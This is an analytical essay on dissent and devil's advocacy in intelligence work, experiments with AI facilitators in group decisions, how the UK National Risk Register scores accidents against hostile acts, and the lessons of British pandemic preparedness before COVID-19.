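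### Structured techniques among intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach devil's advocacy as one of many structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from their own biases. Agencies adopted most of them because they seemed sensible, and few researchers had tested them on working analysts. When Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence for twelve core techniques in 2017, he had to draw largely on research from outside intelligence.

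Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran one of the few direct tests, which examined the analysis of competing hypotheses. In this technique, an analyst lists several explanations, marks which pieces of evidence are inconsistent with each, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The researchers randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem for which the correct probabilities were known. Those taught the technique did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour a preferred explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

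The technique is for checking one's own reasoning, so its weakness isn't direct evidence against devil's advocates. But the test is a reason to be wary of procedures that look rigorous. If trained analysts skip steps in an experiment, they will probably skip some at work, where they have less time.

In 2018, Welton Chang, David Mandel, Philip Tetlock and a colleague gave two general reasons to doubt techniques meant to reduce analysts' bias. First, biases come in opposing pairs, so a technique that makes overconfident analysts less sure will also make underconfident analysts even less sure. Second, two analysts who break the same problem into parts may choose different parts, so the technique can add random error.

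The first of these objections applies to all dissent, sincere or assigned. Nemeth's sincere dissenters made people consider more possibilities, and Schulz-Hardt and his co-authors traced part of the effect of sincere dissent to lower confidence. Whether lower confidence improves forecasts depends on whether the analysts are overconfident, like Friedman's NATO officials, or underconfident, like the Canadians.

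### An AI system as the dissenter

Several experiments since 2025 have put large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into group discussions. An AI devil's advocate would be a demanding test of Nemeth's ideas, because it shows no courage by disagreeing and everyone knows it was told to.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups of junior and senior members that had an AI devil's advocate. One junior member felt less isolated, because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the AI was worth the mental effort if the group was going to make the same decision anyway. The researchers hypothesize that a moderate amount of AI criticism could improve decisions and leave people willing to use it again, while too much would overload and annoy them.

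The first junior's remark suggests that the AI can help without persuading anyone. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. An AI might break unanimity in this way, but a few interview remarks are weak evidence that it does.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 1,475 people in 281 groups, that measured both the discussions and the decisions. Each group did a hidden-profile task, choosing the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Groups had either no help, a single message urging them to share information, a human facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o got the least active members to contribute more, and its groups shared more information, but neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly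 improved the groups' decisions.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but a better one might not have changed the result, since the human facilitators failed too. Sharing more facts was not enough when those still missing could change the answer. Also, the AI's job was to encourage participation, and it did not have to dissent.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 138 groups of three choosing the best candidate for a job. An AI summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, without knowing who the best candidate was. It wrote to everyone in some groups and messaged each member privately in others. When it wrote to everyone, people disclosed significantly more information about the right candidate than without an AI. When it wrote privately, they spent less time repeating what everyone knew. Both kinds of group also exchanged more messages of agreement.

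These results are encouraging for AI facilitation, but they can't show what the dissent contributed, because the same AI was also doing two other jobs. A cleaner experiment would present the same argument, word for word, from a sincere colleague, an assigned colleague or an AI. If Nemeth is right about courage, the AI should do no better than the assigned colleague.

A cheap AI critic could still help an office as small as Israel's by drafting an opposing case for every estimate. But analysts who already discount such papers from a colonel might dismiss them more quickly if there were hundreds of them.

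### From the laboratory to an agency

Laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes dissent difficult in government. Most of the groups consisted of strangers who worked together briefly. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's experiment, structured argument left people less keen to work together again. That did little harm in the laboratory, but it could do lasting damage to the Israeli office, which needs the analysts' cooperation.

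In hidden-profile tasks, the group's members also always have enough information between them to find the answer. That makes the tasks a fair model of the weeks before 7 October 2023, when different parts of Israeli intelligence held different pieces of the warning, but a poor model of cases in which nobody has the decisive fact or the enemy has not yet decided what to do.

The most serious omission is the penalty for dissenting. Nemeth's dissenters were either preprogrammed messages or people who faced no penalty for speaking, so her experiments measure how people react to dissent. They don't show how to get a nervous major to speak up, or whether he will do it again after his colleagues have laughed at him. Fjermestad adds that the experiments leave out leadership, which is present in real organisations, so the students had no equivalent of the chief of Aman to persuade.

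With those reservations, the results favour finding people who already hold the minority view over assigning somebody to argue it. Sincere dissent seems to be effective because it takes courage, which also makes it rare, so an agency would have to protect dissenters from the consequences of speaking up. If nobody disagrees, an assigned critic is still worth having, preferably one who asks questions rather than simply arguing the opposite.

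*Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire that measures how disposed someone is to dissent, developed through four studies with 1,481 people in total. An agency might use it to find staff who can bear being unpopular, but being disposed to dissent is different from sincerely disagreeing with a particular estimate. Someone who objects to every estimate gives a decision-maker no more information than an advocate ordered to object.

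None of these experiments asked people to judge a foreign rival, so they provide little evidence about hawkishness. Sincere dissenters can also be hawkish. The hawks of Team B believed what they said, so by Nemeth's standard they were better dissenters than any devil's advocate the CIA could have appointed.

A direct test would ask groups to interpret an ambiguous move by a rival. Some groups would have a hawkish majority and one sincere dove, and others a dovish majority and one sincere hawk. If Kahneman and Renshon are right that hawks are more persuasive than they deserve to be, the lone hawk should shift the group's view more than the lone dove does. In that case, if an agency's consensus was hawkish about as often as dovish, adding a sincere dissenter every time would make the agency slightly more hawkish overall.

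## How the UK risk register compares accidents with hostile acts

Officials have to decide which dangers to assess before anyone can dispute an assessment. In Britain they do this in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a secret document on the most serious risks to the country. The government also publishes a less detailed version, the National Risk Register (NRR), most recently on 14 July 2026.

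Both documents follow an all-hazards approach, in which officials assess accidents, natural hazards and hostile acts together and prepare for the consequences they share. For example, a hospital that loses power needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line.

### How a risk gets onto the list

The most detailed public account of the procedure for adding a risk is older internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, so some details may have changed. A department that wants to add a risk explains why in writing and cites evidence, such as a recent emergency, new research or a change in an attacker's intentions. A cross-government steering group then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no listed risk has, or is much more likely than listed risks with similar consequences. It also considers where the risk would fall on the matrix and what that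 would mean for emergency planning.

To be included in the register, a risk has to be serious enough to count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's main law on emergencies, or threaten national security in some other way. It also has to be plausible, which can be shown in two ways. One is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. (The guidance also gives this figure as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.) The other is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry out an attack, and that Britain is vulnerable to it.

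A department worried about an unprecedented accident may have no past cases from which to estimate a probability, and it can't cite an enemy's intentions instead, as it could for a hostile act. Under the guidance, officials should set a risk aside for later review if there isn't enough evidence to assess it. So a new kind of attack may be easier to list than a new kind of accident, even in an all-hazards register.

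Officials also leave a risk off the list if a more likely one would do similar damage. This keeps the list short and suits people planning emergency responses, since the same stockpile can be used after either event. It is less helpful for prevention, which depends on knowing the cause.

### How officials write the scenario

The department responsible for the risk then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Every risk gets one, so that nobody compares the best case of one danger with the worst case of another. The department can consult its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics.

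The likelihood score is the chance of that particular scenario, so it depends partly on which scenario officials choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood affecting 10,000 homes has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years, and a flood affecting 100,000 homes has a 0.5% chance. Either might pass as a reasonable worst case. An official who chooses the larger flood will report a less likely and more damaging risk than one who chooses the smaller, even though both accept the same probabilities.

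The pandemic entry shows how much can depend on this choice. Before 2023, its scenario described an illness like influenza. Since COVID-19, officials have widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the NSRA's method, including the use of multiple scenarios, and will apply the results from 2027.

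### How they score it

For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, models and expert judgment to estimate the chance that a scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For hostile acts the period is two years, because such threats can change much faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that assessors weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into a single percentage.

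Both kinds of risk then go into the same five bands. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) also matches these bands to the standard phrases British intelligence analysts use for probability.

| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario | Intelligence analysts' phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
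| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The two vocabularies do not match well. An intelligence analyst calls a 10% chance "highly unlikely", but on the register's scale it scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood, or "high". "Remote chance" covers three of the register's bands, so an analyst who uses the phrase for an attack could mean a score of 1, 2 or 3. Somebody has to choose a more precise number, and there may be little evidence to base it on if the attack is rare.

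Each band covers likelihoods about five times as high as the band below, so a modest exaggeration may not change the score. If the true chance of an attack is 8% and a suspicious analyst puts it at 20%, the score is 4 either way. But an analyst who raises an estimate from 4% to 6% moves the attack up a band. Hawkish bias would probably do the most harm when analysts estimate an attacker's intent.

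Assessors score impact from 0 to 5 under each of seven headings: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international order. Each score reflects the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The overall impact score is 1 (minor), 2 (limited), 3 (moderate), 4 (significant) or 5 (catastrophic). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" attack on a data centre could cause up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

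In 2023 the Cabinet Office said that it combined the seven scores into one. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the most severe consequences now drive the overall score. This may be a new rule or only a clearer description of the old one, but the method of combining scores could make a large difference. A disease that might kill a great many people, scoring 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else, would get less than 2 overall if the seven scores were averaged, but 5 if only the highest counted.

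### Who challenges the scores, and what the public sees

Independently chaired panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the scores. They look for missing information, uncertainty and inconsistent scoring, and point out long-term trends. This is peer review rather than devil's advocacy. The government says the range of people involved helps prevent groupthink, but officials who choose panel members for their expertise may still end up with people who agree.

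The department that owns a risk remains responsible for assessing it, which may create a conflict of interest. It might understate the risk to avoid the cost of preparing, or exaggerate it to win funding. The Cabinet Office can challenge a score, and an unusual score should be easier to spot because every department fills in the same template.

Most risks in the NSRA appear individually on the public matrix, with lines showing how uncertain their scores are. The Cabinet Office groups the most sensitive ones by theme and publishes only their average scores. If a group contained three attacks with impact scores of 5, 2 and 2, the public would see a single entry with a score of 3 and could not tell that one of the attacks would be catastrophic. The government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the register altogether.

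The public version may therefore make hostile acts look milder than the secret one does. Its scores for hostile acts are also harder for outsiders to check. A hydrologist can compare a flood score with rainfall records, but nobody outside government can see the evidence on a foreign state's intentions.

### A pandemic, a terrorist attack and a cyber attack

The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The next table compares three of its entries. The last column is a calculation added here, which puts all three over the same five years. If p is the chance over two years and the danger stays constant, the chance over five years is

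1 − (1 − p)^(5/2).

| Risk | Likelihood in the register | Impact | Likelihood over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% over five years | Catastrophic (5) | 5–25% |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | Over 25% over two years | Significant (4) | Over 51% |
| Cyber attack | 5–25% over two years | Moderate (3) | 12–51% |

The pandemic and the cyber attack have the same likelihood score, but the register scores hostile acts over a shorter time window, so the cyber attack is roughly twice as likely over any given period. A reader who overlooks this will underestimate the likelihood of hostile acts. Even so, the comparison shows that the pandemic's impact is two bands higher, on a scale where each step is large. Separate assessments by a health ministry and a cyber agency would not show this. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population, around 35 million people,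 falls ill.

The pandemic and the terrorist attack are harder to compare. If the pandemic has a 15% chance of happening over five years and the attack has a 60% chance, the pandemic is the greater danger on average only if it would do more than four times as much harm. It almost certainly would, but the matrix doesn't show this. The top band, catastrophic, has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills a few thousand people gets the same score as one that kills a million.

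Water supplies provide a closer comparison, because an accident and an attack can damage the same system. In 2026, officials rated the general failure of water infrastructure as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely, after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought. They put a cyber attack on a water company in the same likelihood band but rated its impact as only moderate, although the attack would probably be more newsworthy. Water failure and a pandemic, which can both happen without a hostile act, are the register's two most severe risks, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body.

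For some risks in the register, the cause makes little difference. A technical fault, a deliberate attack and a solar storm could each deprive Britain of satellite services, and all three have the same likelihood (5–25%) and impact (significant) on the matrix. Different specialists might study each danger, but people who lose satellite navigation will need the same backup in every case.

Unlike the UK risk register, the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, first describes threats to the American homeland and then covers the full range of threats by type and region. This helps readers who want to know about Iran, but gives them no easy way to compare the threat from Iran with the risk of a flood.

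The United States has also had a method closer to the British one. *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* describes hazards by their effects on health, safety and security, the economy, the environment and governance. The British scheme has no separate heading for governance and puts harm to the state mainly under essential services and security. The American method also records how frequent and how predictable a hazard is. British assessors add a confidence rating to their scores, which partly overlaps with predictability. But the rating reflects the strength of the evidence rather than a property of the hazard, so officials can be very confident that earthquakes are unpredictable.

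### Is the register drifting towards adversaries?

A register that security officials help to write might gradually fill up with enemies. The 2026 changes offer a rough check. The government added seven risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The guide to the new edition names three that are hostile:

- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
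- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- interference in the democratic process

It also names four that are not:

- a widespread digital failure, like the global IT outage of July 2024
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

The Cabinet Office's announcement also mentions a cyber attack on police systems, which would make eight additions, four of them hostile. Seven fits the totals better, because the 2025 edition had 89 risks, and adding seven and removing one gives the 2026 total of 95. Officials presumably count one of the eight as part of another entry.

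The risk they removed was a disruption of Russian gas supplies, because Britain now relies less on Russian gas.

Between 43% and 50% of the additions were hostile acts. Of the 88 headings in the 2025 edition's contents list, about 30, or 34%, concern deliberate attacks or armed conflict. Hostile acts make up a larger share of the additions than of the existing list, but the additions raise their share of the whole list by only a percentage point or two. Seven entries are also too few to establish a trend.

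A count of entries leaves out their scores, some of which have risen and others fallen. In 2025 officials lowered the likelihood of a conventional attack on infrastructure from 4 to 3, and in 2026 they raised the impact of water failure to 5. Neither edition shows a clear sign of hawkish drift, although outsiders can't check the scores of the individual attacks that the government averages together.

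Pressure for more attention to adversaries is growing. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) urges the government to stop being "squeamish" about telling the public what threats it faces. The committee is particularly concerned about Russia, China and Iran. It may be right that people know too little about hostile states. But if the government responds by publishing more entries on hostile acts, the public register will look more hawkish even if the secret assessment stays the same.

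The committee's other main complaint is that government plans deal with one emergency at a time, when several may happen together or trigger each other. The older NSRA guidance had the same weakness, because it told officials to note linked risks, such as storms and river floods, but to score only single events.

### Acute and chronic risks

All the scores discussed so far are for acute risks, which in British usage are sudden events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-running pressures that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The government's examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

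The government used to score chronic risks through the same process as acute ones such as floods. To allow this, the older guidance told departments to write the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase over a set period. Officials removed chronic risks from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of these risks in seven themes, using a separate method.

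There are good reasons for the split. It makes no sense to ask how likely climate change is to happen in the next five years, because it is already happening. The remedies also differ, since an emergency planner can arrange boats and shelters for a flood, while a slow problem usually needs a change of policy.

But the split leaves chronic risks out of the comparison that makes the register useful. The Cabinet Office estimated in 2023 that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, while a moderate cyber attack might cause 200 at worst. Only the cyber attack is on the matrix, so a minister who uses the matrix to set priorities won't see antimicrobial resistance there.

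Whether a hazard is labelled chronic or acute decides whether it gets a score, so the difficult cases are hazards that develop slowly and could then cause a sudden disaster. The government has tried to deal with these by requiring risk owners to show how chronic risks contribute to acute events whenever officials update the NSRA or the register. Climate change, for instance, should affect the assessed likelihood of a flood. This works when the sudden event already has an entry; otherwise, a department has to propose one and get the steering group to approve it.

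### What a listing requires in law and practice

Every risk in the NSRA has a lead government department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day. The department assesses the risk and must make sure there are plans for response and recovery. The UK government promised in its 2025 Resilience Action Plan that these departments would plan for every risk in the NSRA. That promise does not cover dangers that officials have set aside for later review.

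The lead-department system is government policy. The Civil Contingencies Act places its legal duties mainly on local bodies such as councils, police forces, fire services and parts of the health service, which must assess the risk of emergencies and maintain plans for them. These duties concern emergencies in general, so a new entry in the national register doesn't create a legal duty by itself, though it gives local planners a scenario and a reason to consider it.

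Local bodies work together in resilience forums, 38 in England and four in Wales, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar groups. The forums can use the secret NSRA as well as the public register, and they publish registers for their own areas. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same five likelihood bands as the national register. It puts an international terrorist attack in the most likely band but gives it the lowest impact score, below food contamination. Local planners evidently don't assume that every hostile act would be a major disaster.

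The government began consulting on the Act in July 2026 and is considering giving regional mayors a larger role in emergencies. It thinks the law is broadly fit for purpose, so major changes to departments' legal duties seem unlikely.

A listing therefore meets the first two of the four tests of bureaucratic standing fairly well. The risk has a named owner, and officials now update the NSRA on a rolling basis instead of in a less frequent cycle. The entry also describes what a response would need, but it doesn't provide the money. Nor does the listing require a minister to answer for that particular risk. A minister gives Parliament an annual statement on resilience, but it can easily leave out most of the register's 95 entries.

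## Whether listing a hazard leads to preparation

Listing a risk gives it an owner, but someone still has to fund and build the preparations. Pandemic influenza is the best British test of whether that happens. Officials named it the country's most significant civil emergency risk in successive assessments from 2005 until just before COVID-19. Yet Hallett (2024), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in the *Module 1 report* that the UK had been ill prepared for any kind of catastrophic emergency.

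### What the top ranking produced

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a note in his first briefing listed pandemic flu as the government's highest risk. It put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. These two figures described different events. The 3% was based on three flu pandemics in the twentieth century, the deadliest of which killed about 228,000 people in the UK. A pandemic that killed 750,000 must have been less likely than 3% a year, but a busy new minister could easily have missed this.

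The ranking did come with real work. The health department published a flu pandemic strategy in 2011, the government stockpiled protective equipment, and officials drafted an emergency bill and planned for large numbers of deaths. The strategy assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die. For the UK's 2020 population, that comes to

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

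The strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, so the UK planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Hallett points out that officials who called the country well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed with this criticism. He told the Inquiry that the government had not thought enough about stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to plan for what to do if all else failed.

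The UK had no system for testing, tracing or isolating people in large numbers. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious diseases, had planned for a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. The government had to build mass testing during the pandemic.

The stockpile helped somewhat. The health department's most senior official said the country never ran out of protective equipment, although some places ran short. Hancock said getting supplies out of the stockpile quickly was difficult. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Inquiry later condemned the waste of billions of pounds on protective equipment.

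### Exercise Cygnus and the work that stopped

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups spent three days rehearsing the response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths expected. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that British plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic.

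During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for such decisions as a direct result.

The rest of the follow-up was slower. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu, and Theresa May, the prime minister, noted it was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee agreed that officials should study whether to keep non-essential workers at home, consider different kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to control the spread. But Hallett found nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then left all three subjects out of its work plan.

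That August, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019 because officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. Hallett thinks the work would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

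Two former ministers defended the diversion. They said it had left the government better prepared for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and had built up stocks of critical medicines. They have a fair point about general capacity, but extra staff couldn't replace a plan for quarantine or for surges in demand for social care.

Pandemic planning lost its staff to a political deadline, not to a foreign enemy, so the model of blame explains the episode better than hawkish bias does. If Britain had left without a deal and medicines had run short, everyone would have known immediately whom to blame. Blame for being unprepared for a pandemic was harder to assign, because a pandemic had no date and three successive health secretaries had been responsible for the 2011 strategy, which nobody had updated.

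### One scenario for every pandemic

The secret risk assessments contained two worst cases for human disease, one for pandemic flu and one for any other new infection.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic flu | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 fell into the gap between them. By June 2023 official figures put the deaths involving it at more than 225,000.

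Officials had assumed that flu could represent every pandemic, following the register's practice of leaving out a risk if a more likely one would do similar damage. This worked badly for prevention, because contact tracing can contain some diseases but not others. British planners thought they could not stop flu, so they had little reason to build a large tracing system.

The estimate for other diseases came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that was much deadlier than COVID-19 but spread less widely. The health department's scientific advisory committee had called an event of that size likely, but warned that it could not estimate anything beyond that. Despite the warning, officials did not add a larger scenario.

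Hallett accepts that flu deserved its high ranking, and that no country could have been fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale. But she rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had appeared since 2002. The Secretariat's former director replied that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have needed more staff than she had. She may well have been right, in which case the Secretariat planned for a single scenario partly because of its budget.

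From 2008 to 2019, the assessments' entry on new diseases also stated repeatedly that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans belonging to two health agencies. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

Officials also planned for flu separately from other diseases. Eight months before Cygnus, they had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. They listed 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had used quarantine and a study of quarantine's costs and benefits. Nobody assigned the actions to anyone, and neither the briefing nor the study was finished. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that might become a pandemic.

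Even an accurate entry might not lead to action. In 2018–19 Northern Ireland's health department recorded in its own risk register that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The department told the Inquiry that it had lacked the resources to do enough about this risk.

### What critics had said about the method

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for the first external review of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which the Academy delivered that September. The Academy recommended several scenarios for each risk and a study of how risks trigger one another. It also thought likelihood should not be the main way to set priorities, because it is often hard to estimate. It said decisions should depend more on how bad an event would be and on what the country could do to prevent it or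 respond.

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the committee called the government's risk assessment centralised, opaque and too inflexible. It also found the government weak on unlikely but very severe dangers, as the Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* notes. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee recommended that the government build general resilience, the capacity to cope with many dangers, rather than try to forecast each one.

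A simple calculation supports this remedy. Suppose that three quite different diseases each have a 2% chance of causing a pandemic in the next five years, and that mass testing would help against all of them. The chance that the country will need mass testing is

1 − 0.98³,

or about 6%, if the three are independent. An official who looks at one disease at a time may never think testing worth the money.

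The Academy's advice to give likelihood less weight is harder to follow. A department could imagine any number of catastrophes, and a government that ignored likelihood would have no way to choose among them. The advice makes most sense as a warning against treating a rough guess as precise, and as a reason to buy things useful in many emergencies.

Secrecy also caused practical problems. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The body that represents English councils did not get the exercise report until 2020, after somebody else went to court for it. It learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, and its chief executive said knowing about the quarantine issue would have changed local plans. Some details of an attack scenario need to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide a shortage of care-home places.

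The short time window is another weakness. Until 2019 the NSRA covered the next 20 years, while a separate assessment of domestic emergencies covered the next five. Officials then merged the two, and departments now estimate likelihood over two to five years. A disaster with a 1 in 500 chance each year has about a 1% chance of happening in five years, but nearly a 10% chance in fifty. A shorter window lowers the estimates for all hazards, and those with constant yearly chances stay in the same order. But growing dangers can rank lower than they would over a longer period, because most of their risk lies outside the window.

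### Groupthink and the case for outside red teams

Many of the Inquiry's witnesses, including a former prime minister and a former health secretary, blamed groupthink or called it a danger. Two rejected this explanation. Hallett observes that the word only describes an outcome, and she looked for its causes. Ministers had not questioned their advisers enough. Scientific committees mostly answered narrow questions from officials and often didn't know what happened to their advice. As a result, three beliefs persisted: that Britain was well prepared, that planning for flu would be enough, and that there was no need to think in advance about measures such as lockdowns.

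Her remedy is the red team, which connects the risk register to the challenge mechanism. She recommended that the British government and the three devolved governments regularly bring in people from outside the civil service to question the evidence, advice and plans for major emergencies. Each team should include both subject experts and people who are simply good at critical thinking. Their views should reach ministers, so that policy is decided by ministers rather than by internal consensus.

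This differs from the Israeli office, whose members work inside the organisation they criticise. Outsiders have less to fear from annoying the analysts, but they know less about the analysts' work.

The Inquiry's evidence suggests that red teams won't be enough on their own. Expert groups, called "challenge groups" in some of the documents, had already reviewed the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. The gap between the two disease scenarios remained after all three reviews. Hallett suspects that these groups had too little freedom to choose what to examine.

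The government also had a sincere dissenter in Mark Walport, its chief scientific adviser. In October 2013 he wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had begun to sound like a broken record. Walport could not get this changed even with direct access to the prime minister, so an outside panel will also need someone who is required to respond to it.

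### What the government accepted

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report. That year's NSRA included more general pandemic scenarios. The government went further in its January 2025 response to the Inquiry, promising more outside challenge and a programme of national exercises. By then it had also set up a single cabinet committee for resilience.

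The government rejected two of the Inquiry's structural changes. Hallett wanted to abolish the lead-department system for emergencies that affect the whole of society, because one department cannot manage them. The government kept the system but gave the Cabinet Office a shared lead. She also wanted an independent statutory body to advise on and assess preparedness. She called this her most important recommendation, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Ministers agreed they needed independent advice but thought they could get it without a new body.

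The next table shows what had become of the main criticisms by July 2026.

| Criticism | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| One scenario for each risk | The pandemic entry now covers every route of transmission. A review is considering several scenarios per risk, with changes from 2027. |
| Too much weight on likelihood | The Cabinet Office has begun a pilot with the Royal Academy that considers impact alongside the country's ability to respond. The register still scores likelihood. |
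| Links between risks | New software shows how risks interact. Departments outside the Cabinet Office were just about to start using it. |
| Short time window | The register still looks two to five years ahead. A separate analysis covers slower dangers. |
| Secrecy | The full assessment is still secret, but the public register contains more about shared consequences and response capabilities. |

The government also adopted part of the red-team recommendation. In 2026, for the first time, it had a team challenge its internal assessment of the country's 23 emergency response capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. This is useful, but the assessment measures those capabilities against the official worst-case scenarios. A similar team in 2019 would probably have noticed the unfinished work from Cygnus, but its scenarios would have been a flu pandemic and a disease that killed 200 people.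 Separate expert panels are responsible for questioning the scenarios themselves. Five were at work by June 2025, and the government was setting up three more.

The closest thing to a duty to respond is a programme in which panels with chairs from outside government will examine the plans for each of the largest emergencies in turn. The UK Government (2025) promised to publish the panels' recommendations with an account of what it had done about them, unless secrecy prevents it. The panels were due to start work in April 2026, but by July the Cabinet Office had run only a pilot.

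Other work has also been slow. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and used its early findings in a new pandemic strategy the following March. Hallett had asked for a public report within three months of every exercise, but the government planned to publish the Pegasus report in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK has begun to check progress itself with a public tracker, which it announced in *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*.

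### The listing or the last disaster?

The burst of activity since 2020 is poor evidence that listing a hazard leads to preparation, because it followed a catastrophe. The best earlier example of new capability for dealing with a listed disease has the same problem. The 2014 assessment listed new infections other than flu separately. In 2015 the health service set up a programme for the most dangerous diseases, and it later commissioned four treatment centres for airborne ones, with two beds each. Britain also established a network to support vaccine development.

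But these measures came during and after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which brought three cases to the UK. The outbreak explains their timing much better than the register entry does. The entry may have influenced their scale, though, since a programme for small numbers of patients suited a scenario with 200 deaths. If so, an entry that underestimated the size of the hazard could have limited the response even after a real outbreak had led to funding.

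Flu is a better case for separating the two effects, because its ranking stayed the same while events changed. The government wrote its flu strategy after the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 and then did not update it for more than eight years, although flu remained the top risk throughout. The main exception is Cygnus, a very large flu exercise that officials organised six years after the pandemic, most likely because flu ranked so high. So the ranking could prompt officials to rehearse, but it was not enough to make them finish the work that the rehearsal showed they needed to do.

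South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015. It then built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it was finding and isolating COVID-19 cases in January 2020. Britain had listed MERS on its national risk register and rehearsed an outbreak, but built nothing comparable. The two countries differ in many other ways, but this suggests that experiencing an outbreak was a stronger motive to prepare than a ranking on a register.

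Experiencing a disaster doesn't reliably lead governments to prepare for the next one either. Swine flu turned out to be mild, with 457 official deaths in the UK, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security.

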